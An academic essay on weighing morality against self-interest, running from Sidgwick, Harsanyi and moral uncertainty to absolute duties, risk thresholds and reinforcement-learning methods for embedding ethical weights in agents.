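It seemed to Sidgwick as clear as any axiom of arithmetic that he should treat others as he thought he ought to be treated, and should promote everybody's happiness. He also thought it irrational for a person to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end.

Sidgwick could not find an argument that would force an egoist, who aims only at his own greatest happiness, to accept the first principle. If the egoist says that his happiness is part of what is good for the universe, we can ask why other people's happiness is not just as good. But he can instead claim only that his happiness is the rational end for *him*. Sidgwick thought common sense gives the egoist some support, because the difference between one person and another is real, and each person is concerned with the quality of their own existence in a way that they are not concerned with anyone else's.

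Skorupski, in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, points out that Sidgwick examined a third method of ethics, intuitionism, but held that only egoism and impartial concern for everyone are grounded in practical reason. Sidgwick thought that familiar rules about justice and other virtues are, on reflection, subordinate to impartial benevolence. So he had two rankings to reconcile, as the finder does.

If God rewarded people for doing their duty, duty would always be in their interest. Sidgwick wished this were true but found no intuition that it was. Without that assumption, he expected reason to still support duty in the ordinary cases where it is also in our interest. In the rarer cases where duty and self-interest conflict, practical reason would be "divided against itself", and we would act on whichever set of non-rational impulses was stronger.

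A combined function can still describe the finder correctly if he consistently weighs sympathy against greed at a certain rate, which is then his *w*. Sidgwick doubted that any value of *w* is more reasonable than another.

### No "ought" beyond the two

Brown's pluralists expect a person to weigh the verdicts of morality and prudence against each other. Other philosophers use "normative pluralism" for the stronger view that no result of this weighing could be correct. *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False* (Case, 2016) describes an employee who morally ought to report an unethical boss but prudentially ought to keep quiet, because she would face reprisals. Most of us would think there is a further fact about what she just plain ought to do, or ought to do *simpliciter*. Pluralists in the stronger sense deny this.

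They have different reasons. David Copp argues that no standpoint has the authority to determine the relative importance of the others, and thinks the idea of such a standpoint is incoherent. Evan Tiffany holds that "she has a reason to report him" is an incomplete thought until we specify the type of reason. Mathea Slåttholm Sagdahl thinks the idea of a plain "ought" is coherent but that nothing satisfies it.

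Case objects that pluralists have trouble deciding which standards count. If every coherent set of rules gives people reasons, so does the constitution of the Satanic Grave Robbers Society, an example he takes from Dale Dorsey. Tiffany would reply that most of us are not partisans of that society, much as a hockey fan may support the Canucks and not the Maple Leafs. Case argues that if partisanship doesn't affect what reasons we have, every standard competes with an opposite one, such as etiquette with rudeness, and no fact could ever favour one act over another. He compares this to Burmese rebels who addressed everybody as "master", the title that British officers had demanded for themselves. If partisanship does affect our reasons, a person's own attitudes determine what she ought to do, and pluralism has turned into subjectivism.

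Case regards both results as defeats for the pluralist. But someone who wants a combined function could happily accept subjectivism, because *w* more or less measures a person's degrees of partisanship towards morality and towards themselves.

A pluralist can instead admit only some standards, perhaps morality and self-interest. Case doubts that we can explain why these two qualify and love of the moon does not without relying on a view about what people ought *simpliciter* to care about. Sagdahl tries to avoid this problem by starting from reasons instead of standards. In her view, moral and prudential reasons are both genuine, but they form two sets, and no reason in one set is stronger than, weaker than or equal to a reason in the other. She develops this view from Sidgwick's remark that a human being is both a whole in himself and part of a larger whole.

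Hambly (2024), in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason*, asks why there should be only two sets of reasons. A person also belongs to a family, a nation and a species, and could take up the point of view of each. Hambly also adapts Derek Parfit's reply to Sidgwick. Parfit thought that we can compare the two kinds of reasons from our actual, personal point of view, without needing a third, neutral one. Suppose you must give a benefit to either A or B. If you imagine that both are strangers, you notice certain reasons. If you then imagine that you are A, you notice another reason, that the benefit would go to you. Changing your point of view helped you notice these reasons but did not create them, so you can still ask which are stronger. This reply seems right. The two standpoints show that there are two kinds of reasons, but it takes a further argument to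 show that they can't be compared.

### Trivial costs and large gains

Most critics of pluralism rely on cases where a great deal of one value is at stake and very little of the other. In one by Roger Crisp, which Hambly discusses, you have to go through one of two doors. If you go through door A, you will feel a minor twinge in your leg. If you go through door B, you will feel nothing, but a stranger out of sight will get an extremely painful electric shock. You have a prudential reason to choose B and a moral reason to choose A, and it seems obvious that you ought to choose A. If so, at least some moral reasons outweigh some prudential ones.

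Sagdahl first answered this argument in *The Argument from Nominal–Notable Comparisons, ‘Ought All Things Considered’, and Normative Pluralism* (2014). She thinks that on a good theory of prudence, door B is usually bad for you too, because the kind of person who would choose it is likely to have a worse life. Choosing A is then both moral and prudent, so we don't have to compare morality with prudence to say that you ought to choose it. To make the two conflict, we have to imagine someone who feels no guilt, has no interest in love or respect, and runs almost no risk of punishment. Sagdahl suspects that our intuitions about such a strange person are unreliable.

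Hambly points out that this answer depends on what prudence is. It works badly if a person's good consists of pleasure or of getting what they want. The suspicion about intuitions also threatens Sagdahl's own view. She believes that this strange person has sufficient reason to choose door A, but we have no better way of knowing that than of knowing the fact she wants us to doubt.

Ruth Chang, in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, uses a similar case against Sidgwick. You are leading a marathon with a mile to go when you see a stranger drowning in a pond. You don't care about morality, and nobody will ever know if you run past. Chang thinks it is still clear that you have more reason to stop. She compares this to hiring a philosopher. One candidate is quite original but knows little history, and the other is very unoriginal but knows slightly more. We prefer the first because originality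 and a sense of history are both parts of philosophical talent, and the first candidate's originality adds more to it than the second's slightly better grasp of history. Chang suggests that some more comprehensive value similarly includes both the stranger's life and your victory. This value has no name, but sexual harassment had no name either until fairly recently, and people could still refer to it.

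Chang accepts that some things are too different to be parts of anything larger. It makes no sense, for example, to ask whether a red stick or a heavy stick has more of some combination of colour and mass. But morality and self-interest look more like the merits of novels and of sculptures, which we can compare as art, because we can say that a tiny pleasure matters less than a life. In *All Things Considered* (2004), Chang adds that Sidgwick never argued that the two were incomparable, but couldn't see how to put them together. I think that is fair in the sense that matters here, because Sidgwick's point about the separateness of persons explains why an egoist can resist conversion, but doesn't show that the egoist's reasons have no weight relative to other people's.

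Easy cases show that moral value and self-interest can be compared, but they don't determine the exact weight *w*. Suppose avoiding the twinge is worth 1 to you and sparing the stranger the shock has a moral value of 1,000. Choosing door A then requires only that *w* be above 0.001. A reverse case, where you could avoid a trivial fib by giving up your career, might show that *w* is below 1,000. Every weight between these limits is consistent with our intuitions about both cases, and the wallet's threshold of 0.4 lies between them. A person might have only a range of weights, not an exact one, and be sure of a choice only when every weight in the range supports it.

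Chang also doubts that the weight stays the same from one choice to the next. Suppose your mother sends you fifty dollars, and you could use it either to save two children from starvation or to buy yourself a superb meal of duck confit. Chang thinks the two values compare differently if you are comfortably at home than if you are in hospital, recovering from a painful illness, with a tray of red Jell-O and mashed peas. A defender of the formula can answer that the duck does a patient more good, so *s* has changed and *w* has not. Chang's example about distance is harder to answer this way. A victim's being far away seems to make helping less pressing if the question is whether you are doing your duty, but it makes helping count for more if the question is which act would be most saintly. The values and the facts are the same in both choices, but what matters in the choice is different. If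 she is right, a single weight can cover both only if we include what matters in the choice in our description of the outcome, and the function predicts less as we add more to that description.

### Harsanyi's theorem inside one person

If a person has exact preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a strong argument that her overall utility must be a weighted sum of moral value and self-interest.

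John Harsanyi proved the theorem behind it in 1955, about societies. If each citizen's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the social ranking does too, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every citizen is, then social utility is a weighted sum of the citizens' utilities. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, describes the result as a sum of "suitably normalized" individual welfare functions. Nothing in the mathematics requires the rankings to belong to different people, so we can replace the citizens with two rankings held by one person. (Harsanyi himself separated people's ethical preferences from their personal ones, but for a different purpose.)

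The theorem then needs four assumptions.

1. The person's prudential ranking satisfies the axioms, so numbers *s* represent it.
2. Her moral ranking satisfies them too, so numbers *m* represent it.
3. Her overall ranking, which determines what she chooses, also satisfies them.
4. If two options tie both morally and prudentially, they tie overall. If one option is better in one respect and at least as good in the other, it is better overall.

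It follows that U = s + w·m represents her overall ranking, for some positive *w*. (The options must be varied enough that *s* and *m* are not just the same information on two scales.)

We can see why on a graph where each option is a point, with *s* on the horizontal axis and *m* on the vertical axis. A lottery between two options is a point on the straight line between them, and an even chance of each is the midpoint. By the fourth assumption, the overall ranking depends only on the positions of the points.

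If two options P and Q tie overall, then by independence any lottery between them ties with both, so every point on the line from P to Q is equally good. If we replace P with an even chance of P or some third option R, and Q with an even chance of Q or R, the new options also tie by independence. Each has moved halfway towards R, so the line between them is parallel to the line from P to Q. The same reasoning applies to other options and probabilities, so the lines of equally good points are always straight and parallel. The person therefore exchanges moral value for self-interest at the same rate everywhere. Since her overall utility for a lottery is also the average of its prizes' utilities, it must be a weighted sum of the two.

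This means the combined function can be tested against what somebody does. If the finder is indifferent between keeping the wallet and returning it, so that his weight is 0.4, he must also be willing to give up as much as 200 for any act with a moral value of 500, and 40 for an act with a moral value of 100. If he isn't, at least one of the assumptions is false of him.

People might well violate these assumptions. For example, a compromise in which the finder returns the wallet but keeps some of the cash might be exactly as good for him, and exactly as good morally, as tossing a coin between keeping everything and returning everything. The fourth assumption then implies that he is indifferent between the two. But he may feel that a decent person would choose the compromise rather than leave it to chance whether he keeps everything. If he says that tossing the coin is itself morally worse,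 he denies that the two options tie morally, and his moral ranking may no longer satisfy independence. A ranking that gives some duty absolute priority violates continuity, so the theorem does not apply to it either.

### Where the weight comes from

The theorem proves that a weight exists but doesn't determine its value, because the unit of *m* is still arbitrary. The table shows the same moral view on three scales. As before, keeping the wallet is worth 400 to the finder.

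| Moral value of returning the wallet | What the finder does if *w* = 1 | Weight at which the acts tie |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Returns it | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | Returns it | 0.4 |
| 100 | Keeps it | 4 |

Giving morality and self-interest equal weight, by setting the weight to 1, means nothing until we have chosen the units. A weight of 1 produces opposite choices in the second and third rows, where the moral views are identical.

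We could try to choose them by a natural rule that sets the worst available option at 0 and the best at 1 on each scale, then adds the scores. For the wallet, keeping it scores 1 for self-interest and 0 for morality, returning it scores 0 and 1, and the acts tie. Now suppose the finder could also use the bank card in the wallet, with a self-interest value of 2,000 and a moral value of −1,000. Keeping only the wallet now scores 0.2 for self-interest and 0.5 for morality, or 0.7 in total, while returning it still scores 1. Adding a worse crime to the options has broken the tie in favour of returning the wallet, and it is hard to see why it should.

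The alternative is to get the weight from the person. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes an agent's preferences as a compromise between self-interest and moral commitment. He notes that Amartya Sen and the philosopher Daniel Hausman agree that people make this compromise but disagree about whether to call it a preference. Sen thinks that a person who acts on the compromise goes against her own preferences, while Hausman thinks that the compromise is what she prefers. On either view, two people can accept the same moral theory and give morality different weights. Makins adds that the one who cares less about morality may deserve criticism, but her attitudes can be coherent, so she is not irrational in the sense that decision theory studies.

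Hammond takes a similar approach to comparisons of welfare between people. He thinks they express ethical preferences, for example for making sick people healthy or poor people rich, rather than measure a hidden quantity in everybody. If the analogy holds, *w* is a further judgement, not something we discover by inspecting *s* and *m* more closely.

Chang would object that this changes the subject from how much reason a person has to want something to how strongly she wants it. She can know that her weight is 0.3 and still wonder whether it should be higher, and facts about her preferences can't settle that question. The objection seems correct, but a weight taken from preferences can still be somewhat useful to her. She may be certain about a few simple choices, calculate the weight they imply, and find that it conflicts with what she was about to do in a complicated one. She then has to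 change her mind about something, though she can't learn from the function what to change.

### Swamping

An impartial moral term counts everyone's welfare equally, and there are so many people that self-interest rarely makes a difference to the total unless *w* is tiny. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty call this kind of effect "swamping".

In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) gives the example of choosing between spending £20 on a meal at an Indian restaurant and spending it on four bednets, which would protect eight children against malaria. Suppose, for illustration, that the meal is worth 1 to you, that preventing a child's death has a moral value of 10,000, and that protecting a child has a 1-in-200 chance of preventing their death. Then the protection is worth 50 per child, or 400 for all eight. If moral value has a weight of 1, you should buy the nets, and keep buying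 them until giving up another £20 would hurt you 400 times as much as missing the meal.

Lowering the weight *w* enough to justify the meal would also justify letting a baby drown. The meal is justified if *w* is below 1/400, or 0.0025. If *w* is 0.002, the nets score 0.8 and the meal scores 1. In Chang's example, you could save a drowning baby by ruining your expensive Italian shoes. With the same weight, saving the baby scores 10,000 × 0.002 = 20. If the shoes cost £600 and are worth thirty meals to you, they score 30, so by this scoring you should keep them dry.

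No value of *w* gives both of the verdicts that most people want, so we have to change the moral term. If distant children count for a fifth as much as one in front of you, and *w* is 0.01, the nets score 0.8 and the baby scores 100. That fits common opinion, but Peter Singer and Peter Unger deny that distance can matter in this way. Chang describes a possible reply, that a child on your doorstep makes an immediate demand on you that a child on the other side of the world does not.

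We could also put a ceiling on the moral term. With a ceiling of 10,000 and a weight of 0.01, the moral term could never outweigh more than a hundred meals' worth of self-interest. But saving a thousand babies would then score no more than saving one, which is absurd when choosing which boat to steer towards. Another approach leaves the moral term uncapped and limits what people are morally required to do, though such limits are difficult to express in a single ranking.

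Or we could accept the result. Sidgwick acknowledged that utilitarianism requires us to sacrifice more of our private interests for the general happiness than common sense does. Somebody who finds the argument for impartiality convincing may conclude that the restaurant meal is hard to justify, and that common sense requires too little of us. The example shows only that adjusting *w* to avoid this conclusion would commit her to worse ones.

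### Not knowing the weight

Some philosophers treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about the weather. For each act, they multiply its value according to each moral theory by the probability that the theory is true, add the results, and choose the act with the highest total. This is called maximizing expected choiceworthiness, and it has the same problems with units and swamping.

Makins describes a lottery winner who could give money to the Malaria Consortium, a charity, or to her family. The winner assigns a probability of 0.4 to an impartial theory, under which the gifts are worth 1,000 and 10, and 0.6 to a theory that favours relatives, under which they are worth 40 and 60. The charity scores 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the family scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. So she should give to charity, although she thinks the theory that favours relatives is more likely. The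 charity wins as long as the impartial theory has a probability of more than about 2 percent.

But the impartial theory's numbers have no fixed unit. If we divide them by 100, they become 10 and 0.1 and still represent the same theory. The charity now scores 28 and the family about 36, so she should give to her family. Makins concludes that something that depends on an arbitrary choice of scale does not count as a recommendation.

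His solution is to replace each theory's values with the agent's own desires. The lottery winner should ask how much she would want to make each gift if the impartial theory were true, given everything else she cares about. Suppose her answers are 70 for the charity and 50 for her family, since she loves her relatives whatever the theory implies. If her numbers for the other theory stay at 40 for the charity and 60 for her family, the charity scores 52 overall and the family 56. All four numbers measure the strength of one person's desires, so the problem of units does not arise in the same way. The method also works for a theory like the Ten Commandments, which forbids acts without assigning them numerical values.

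The philosopher Richard Bradley has questioned whether we can compare a desire on one supposition with a desire on another. Makins replies that we do it all the time, as when we say that a trip to the beach is attractive if it is sunny but not if it rains. The more serious limitation is that his method prevents swamping only for people whose desires are moderate. It does not prevent swamping for someone who would care a hundred times as much if the impartial theory were true.

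The same difficulty arises when a person is unsure of *w* itself. MacAskill defines choiceworthiness as taking into account all relevant considerations, including prudential ones, so theories with different weights count as different theories. Suppose the finder thinks the right weight is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. The average is 0.55, so returning the wallet has an expected score of 550, against 400 for keeping it. But he could equally well use moral units and write U = s/w + m. Keeping the wallet then scores 4,000 if *w* is 0.1 and 400 if it is 1, an average of 2,200, while returning it scores 1,000 either way, so he should keep it. The two formulas rank the options the same way for any known weight. They can disagree under uncertainty because averaging with the first treats money as mattering equally on both hypotheses, while averaging with the second treats morality that way. The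 finder has to choose between these assumptions before he can use the calculation to decide.

### Different attitudes to risk

Even with a known weight, *s* and *m* may respond differently to risk. Suppose a woman has wealth of 100 and will give a tenth of her final wealth to charity. She can take a bet with an even chance of leaving her with 190 or 50. Let her self-interest be the logarithm of her wealth, so that doubling her money always does her the same amount of good. The bet gives an average of (ln 190 + ln 50)/2, or about 4.580, and refusing gives ln 100, or about 4.605. Judged by self-interest alone, the bet is as good as having about 97.5 for certain, so she should refuse it.

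The charity can do as much good with its last pound as with its first, so moral value rises linearly with her wealth. The bet averages 120, so morally she should accept it.

Harsanyi's theorem covers this case because both functions satisfy the axioms. Her overall utility is ln *x* + *w·x*, where *x* is her final wealth. The bet lowers the self-interest term by 0.0256 and raises the moral term by 20*w*, so she accepts if *w* is above about 0.0013. With a weight of 0.001, she refuses. But if she had 200 and the bet were twice as large, the same weight would give a moral gain of 0.04, the loss to self-interest would still be 0.0256, and she would accept. She becomes more willing to take risks as she gets richer, because each extra unit of wealth adds less to the logarithm but the same amount to the moral term.

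If she can divide the bet, she can do better by setting aside the charity's 10 now and betting only that. The charity ends up with 19 or 5, an average of 12, the same average as if she had bet everything. She keeps 90 for certain, as she would have if she had refused the bet. With separate accounts, she can take the attitude to risk that suits each value, which resembles Yudkowsky's advice to buy warm feelings and good deeds separately. But she still uses one combined function to decide how much goes into each account.

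Neither solution is available if her attitude to her own risks follows the pattern Allais identified. In that case, no utility function represents her prudential preferences over lotteries, so there is nothing to add to the moral term.

### Different attitudes to time

Many people care less about a benefit the further off it is. Suppose a man will have to choose, in ten years, between a gain worth 10 to himself and a good deed whose weighted moral value is 5. He multiplies selfish gains by 0.9 for each year of delay. He doesn't discount moral gains, because he sees no reason why people's suffering should matter less when it happens later.

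| Years until the choice | Selfish gain | Moral gain | What he plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 5 | The good deed |
| 7 | 4.8 | 5 | The good deed |
| 6 | 5.3 | 5 | Take the selfish gain |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Take the selfish gain |

He sincerely plans to do the good deed but changes his mind after about three and a half years, without learning anything new. Hammond discusses plans that people revise even though nothing unforeseen has happened, and credits the economist Robert Strotz with the first formal study of them, in 1956. Such a person can predictably waste money, because he would pay today to commit himself to the good deed and pay later to get out of the commitment.

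His ranking changes because he adds a discounted term to an undiscounted one. Neither attitude to time would cause this by itself. If he discounted both gains by a factor of 0.9 a year, their present values would grow at the same rate as the date approached, and their order would never change. At any moment he satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions and gives moral value a definite weight, but that weight changes over time. Ten years ahead, a unit of moral value is worth 2.9 units of selfish gain to him, and on the day it is worth 1. Hammond's own approach rules this out because it requires an agent's later decisions to be consistent with what was right when he considered the whole sequence.

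The simplest fix is to discount both at the same rate, or not to discount either. The man's choices then become consistent but always selfish, because the 10 for self-interest outweighs the 5 for moral value at every date. If he still wants to carry out his plan, he has to more than double the weight he gives to moral value. He has good reason to stop discounting self-interest anyway. If self-interest is what is good for him over his whole life, a benefit doesn't count for less because it comes at sixty, and his discounting reflects impatience.

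He could also keep both attitudes and manage the conflict. He might give the money away now, while he still wants to, or put it where he can't get it back. If he can't commit himself in advance, he should at least predict that he will take the selfish gain, and avoid plans that depend on his refusing it.

Sometimes the discount is an estimate of risk. Suppose the man has a 10 percent chance of dying each year, and the good deed will benefit others whether or not he is alive. His selfish gain of 10 is then worth 3.5 today because he has only a 35 percent chance of living to enjoy it. If he must choose today, he should choose the good deed. If he can wait, he should plan to take the selfish gain if he survives and leave instructions for the good deed if he doesn't. When he reaches the date, he knows he is alive, so he can take the 10 without having changed his mind.

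## Absolute duties and small risks

Some people wouldn't keep a stranger's wallet however much money was in it. They think no gain to themselves could make up for a theft, so giving honesty a high weight wouldn't capture their view. Philosophers say that they give honesty absolute priority, or lexical priority, because they rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. Dictionaries order words by their first letters and use the second letters only to break ties. These people likewise rank outcomes by moral value and consider self-interest only when the moral values tie.

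Many people think that at least some duties are absolute. Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that we must never break certain rules, whatever the consequences. As with Ann's promise, no finite penalty is equivalent to such a rule, and choices that involve risk raise a further problem that changing the size of the penalty doesn't solve.

### Why the numbers run out

We can write each outcome as a pair, with moral value first and self-interest second, such as A = (1, 0), B = (0, 100) and C = (0, 0). Somebody who gives morality absolute priority prefers A to B and B to C. The continuity axiom then implies that some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

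Suppose she compares lotteries by their average moral value and breaks ties by their average self-interest. A lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise has an average moral value of *p*, while B has none. So she prefers the lottery to B even if *p* is one in a billion. If *p* is zero, the lottery is just C, which is worse than B. No value of *p* makes her indifferent, so continuity fails and she can't be maximizing the expected value of any utility function.

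Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 put the three outcomes in the right order, but they make a coin toss between A and C exactly as good as B, whereas she prefers the coin toss.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that if moral value and self-interest can each be any real number, no utility function can represent her ranking, even when there is no risk. Suppose there were such a function U. Write (*m*, 1) for an option with moral value *m* and self-interest 1. At every level of moral value *m*, she prefers (*m*, 1) to (*m*, 0), so there is a gap between U(*m*, 0) and U(*m*, 1). The gaps for different levels never overlap, because at any higher level *n*, she prefers even (*n*, 0) to (*m*, 1). Every gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers, so we could pick a different fraction for every real number *m*. But Georg Cantor had shown that there are more real numbers than fractions,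 so U can't exist.

The proof doesn't work if moral value comes in whole units, such as the number of wallets somebody returns. If self-interest is never negative, the function U = m + s/(1 + s) ranks outcomes correctly when they are certain, because s/(1 + s) is always less than 1 and can't make up for a single wallet. Under risk, it leads to choices that no absolutist would accept. Raising s from 0 to 400 adds about 0.998 to U, so the finder would accept a 99 percent chance of failing to return a wallet in exchange for that gain.

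### How large a weight is enough?

A large finite weight on moral value can still produce the same choices as an absolute duty in many situations. Suppose that keeping a wallet never gains the finder more than G and always reduces moral value by 1,000. Any weight above G/1,000 then makes him return every wallet. If no wallet in the city is worth more than 50,000 to him, a weight of 51 is enough, and he will treat wallets exactly as someone would who refuses to steal no matter how much he could gain.

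Suppose he isn't sure that keeping the wallet would wrong anybody, because the owner may have thrown it away. If the probability of a wrong is *p*, the expected moral loss is 1,000*p*, and the weight has to exceed G/(1,000*p*). The table shows how the required weight grows as *p* falls when G is 400.

| Probability that keeping the wallet is wrong | The weight must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 4 |
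| 1 in 1,000 | 400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 400,000 |

Any finite weight is too small if the probability of stealing is low enough. If we know the smallest probability the finder will ever face, we can choose a weight large enough for it, but that weight also applies to his other choices. With a weight just above 400,000, he would give up 400,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing one wallet.

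### Computing a sufficient weight

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proves a general theorem about when a finite weight is enough. The theorem concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program can be in any of a finite number of states, and a policy specifies which action it takes in each.

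The rewards have three parts: progress towards the program's own goal, penalties for violating norms, and bonuses for praiseworthy acts. A policy counts as ethical if no other policy has smaller expected penalties and none has larger expected bonuses. The program should learn whichever ethical policy is best for its own goal, so morality has absolute priority. According to the theorem, if an ethical policy exists, there is a finite weight for the moral rewards such that every policy with the highest total reward is ethical and serves the program's goal at least as well as any other ethical policy. Building such a weight into the rewards is called "ethical embedding".

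The proof relies on the fact that there are finitely many policies and each unethical one falls short morally by a definite amount. For each unethical policy, a large enough weight on moral value makes this shortfall outweigh whatever the policy gains for the program's own goal, and the largest of these weights is enough for all of them. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit formula for the weight. It is the largest ratio of gain in self-interest to loss in moral value, across every rival policy and state, plus a small margin. For the wallets, this is G/1,000 plus a margin.

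The 2021 paper illustrates the method with a game in which rubbish blocks a program's path. It can throw the rubbish at another agent, move it without bothering anyone, or take the time to push it into a bin. These are the expected rewards from the start of the game:

| Policy | Own goal | Penalties | Bonuses | Weights at which it scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | Below 0.24 |
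| Leave the other agent alone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

At a weight of 0.7, using the bin scores 0.59 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 2.27, the same as leaving the other agent alone. The researchers therefore set the weight at 0.71, and the program learned to use the bin.

The theorem is consistent with the result about small probabilities because a finite problem has a fixed smallest probability. Suppose we remove the bin from the game, and a throw hits the other agent only once in a hundred times. The expected penalty falls from 10 to 0.1, and the required weight rises from 0.24 to 24. So a sufficient weight depends on the problem as well as on the values, and a program may need a new weight when it moves to a new problem.

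The assumption that an ethical policy exists, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare to the principle that "ought" implies "can", is also stronger than it looks. It requires a single policy to have both the smallest penalties and the largest bonuses, which is impossible if the only way to rescue somebody is to violate a norm. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) presents the method with a looser definition, by which a policy is ethical if it maximizes the sum of penalties and bonuses. Some policy always does in a finite problem, but a large enough bonus can then outweigh the penalty for a violation, which the original definition was meant to prevent.

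The 2025 work also describes a robot that delivers packages across a bridge. The robot must not push people into the water, and it must rescue anyone who is drowning. If we treat both duties as strict limits and tolerate no failures, every available action may be forbidden. Giving morality absolute priority over self-interest doesn't settle what to do when two absolute duties conflict.

We could also rank the duties. The 2023 paper proves that in any finite problem, positive weights can reproduce an absolute ranking of any number of values. We combine all the values except the highest-ranked into one score, then find a weight that puts the highest-ranked value above that score. In the paper's example, four actions are each scored on three values, with the third value ranked highest, then the first, then the second. Weights of 10, 1 and 100 put the actions in the right order, but so do 3,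 1 and 4, so the weights needn't be enormous. The computation is harder. The algorithm handled up to seven values and almost a million states in under five hours, but the computation required grew exponentially with the number of values. Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) say that the version for several agents works only for small problems, and propose an extension that uses deep reinforcement learning.

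*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to a self-driving car whose values are safety, comfort and achievement (the car's own objective). The car's behaviour depends on how these values are ranked.

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make two objections to this line of work. The first is that a fixed ranking can't represent how the relative importance of moral considerations varies with the situation, as most philosophers think it does. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise, for instance, but in another situation the promise might matter more than the child's welfare. The second is that achievement belongs to self-interest, not morality, yet the method allows it any rank except the highest, so an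 agent may put its own goal above some moral values. In their view, the agent would reliably choose the most advantageous of the moral policies only if achievement always came last.

### Infinite penalties

A philosopher who believes in absolute duties wants to judge every risk, however small, so she can't choose a weight to suit a particular problem. If she assigns an infinite penalty to violating a duty, multiplying it by any positive probability still gives an infinite penalty. An act with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing an innocent person would then score the same as certain murder, and she would have no reason to prefer the first.

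We can avoid this by keeping two numbers for each act. The first is −1 if the act violates a duty and 0 if it doesn't, and the second measures everything else. We average each number separately and compare the second averages only if the first ones tie. A one-in-a-billion risk now scores −0.000000001 and certain murder scores −1, so she can tell them apart. But she still has to minimize the probability of a violation, however much worse this makes everything else, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls "implausibly fanatical".

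Driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, and perhaps everything we do risks causing somebody's death. Two acts rarely carry exactly the same risk, so the second number, which includes the friend's flight and the driver's own interests, would almost never matter. Chad Lee-Stronach keeps the two numbers but ignores sufficiently small probabilities. This makes the trip permissible, but we then need to know how small a probability must be before we can ignore it.

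### Thresholds and the two skiers

An alternative is to forbid an act only if its probability of violating a duty reaches some threshold, such as 0.1 percent. Douglas Portmore, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith object that any such figure is arbitrary. It is hard to see why the limit should be 0.1 percent and not 0.2. The objection doesn't seem fatal, because a speed limit is also somewhat arbitrary, and a person might be unsure where the threshold is.

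Jackson and Smith have a more serious objection. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who would cause its avalanche. According to your moral theory, you should kill someone who is deliberately attacking others, but you must never kill someone who endangers them innocently. You don't know whether the skiers realize what they are doing.

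Suppose the threshold is 10 percent, and each of two skiers has an independent 6 percent chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first skier, because 6 percent is below the threshold, and you may shoot the second for the same reason. But the probability that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.64 percent, so you may not shoot both.

An absolutist could answer that we should assess each shot separately and ignore the combination. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you have only one bullet but are such a good marksman that you can kill both skiers with it. That single shot has an 11.64 percent risk, so it is forbidden. It would be strange if you were allowed to save all twenty people with two bullets but not with one.

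The problem is more familiar in public life. Any court system runs some risk of imprisoning an innocent person, and a large enough system is almost certain to do so eventually. If the probability of *ever* doing this had to stay below a threshold, the courts would have to close. Applying the threshold to each trial separately would allow any number of wrongful convictions, given enough trials. Sven Ove Hansson suggests asking instead whether exposing a person to the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits her. That may be a better question about courts and traffic, but it doesn't help much with the skiers, because they don't benefit from the practice of shooting skiers.

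### A threshold for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied for the absolutist in 2008, arguing that the threshold should apply to the risk of violating each person's rights, not to the total risk of violating anybody's. On this view, you may shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because each has only a 6 percent chance of being wrongly killed. Many deontologists have an independent reason to accept this reply, since they think that we owe duties to individuals and shouldn't add up small risks to different people as if one person bore them all.

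It solves the case of the skiers, but the same problem comes back when the risks all fall on one person. Suppose an act on Monday would save ten people, with a 6 percent chance of violating Ann's rights. An act on Tuesday would save ten more, with another, independent 6 percent chance of violating her rights. Each act is permitted. But a single act that saved all twenty would have an 11.64 percent chance of violating Ann's rights at least once, so it would be forbidden. Michael Huemer made this kind of objection in 2010, and Jackson and Smith made it later.

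Huemer also objects that the rule spreads risk perversely. Suppose you must either expose one person to an 11 percent risk of wrongful death or expose a hundred people to independent risks of 9 percent each. With a threshold of 10 percent for each person, you must expose the hundred. On average nine of them will die, and the chance that at least one will is about 99.99 percent. An absolutist who cares about innocent people could hardly want this result. The reply by Aboodi, Borer and Enoch answers the example it was designed for, but it doesn't make thresholds consistent in general.

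### A ceiling on everything else

Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach instead keep ordinary finite utilities and cap the total utility of lower-priority values. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, saving lives can never have a total utility of more than 100, however many lives there are, and killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never permissible, but an act with up to a 10 percent risk of doing so can be if enough lives are at stake.

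This is the large finite weight again, but the limit on gains now comes from the agent's own values, so no increase in what is on offer can exceed it. In the wallet example, G was the largest gain that happened to be available, so a wallet with more money could lead the agent to break the rule.

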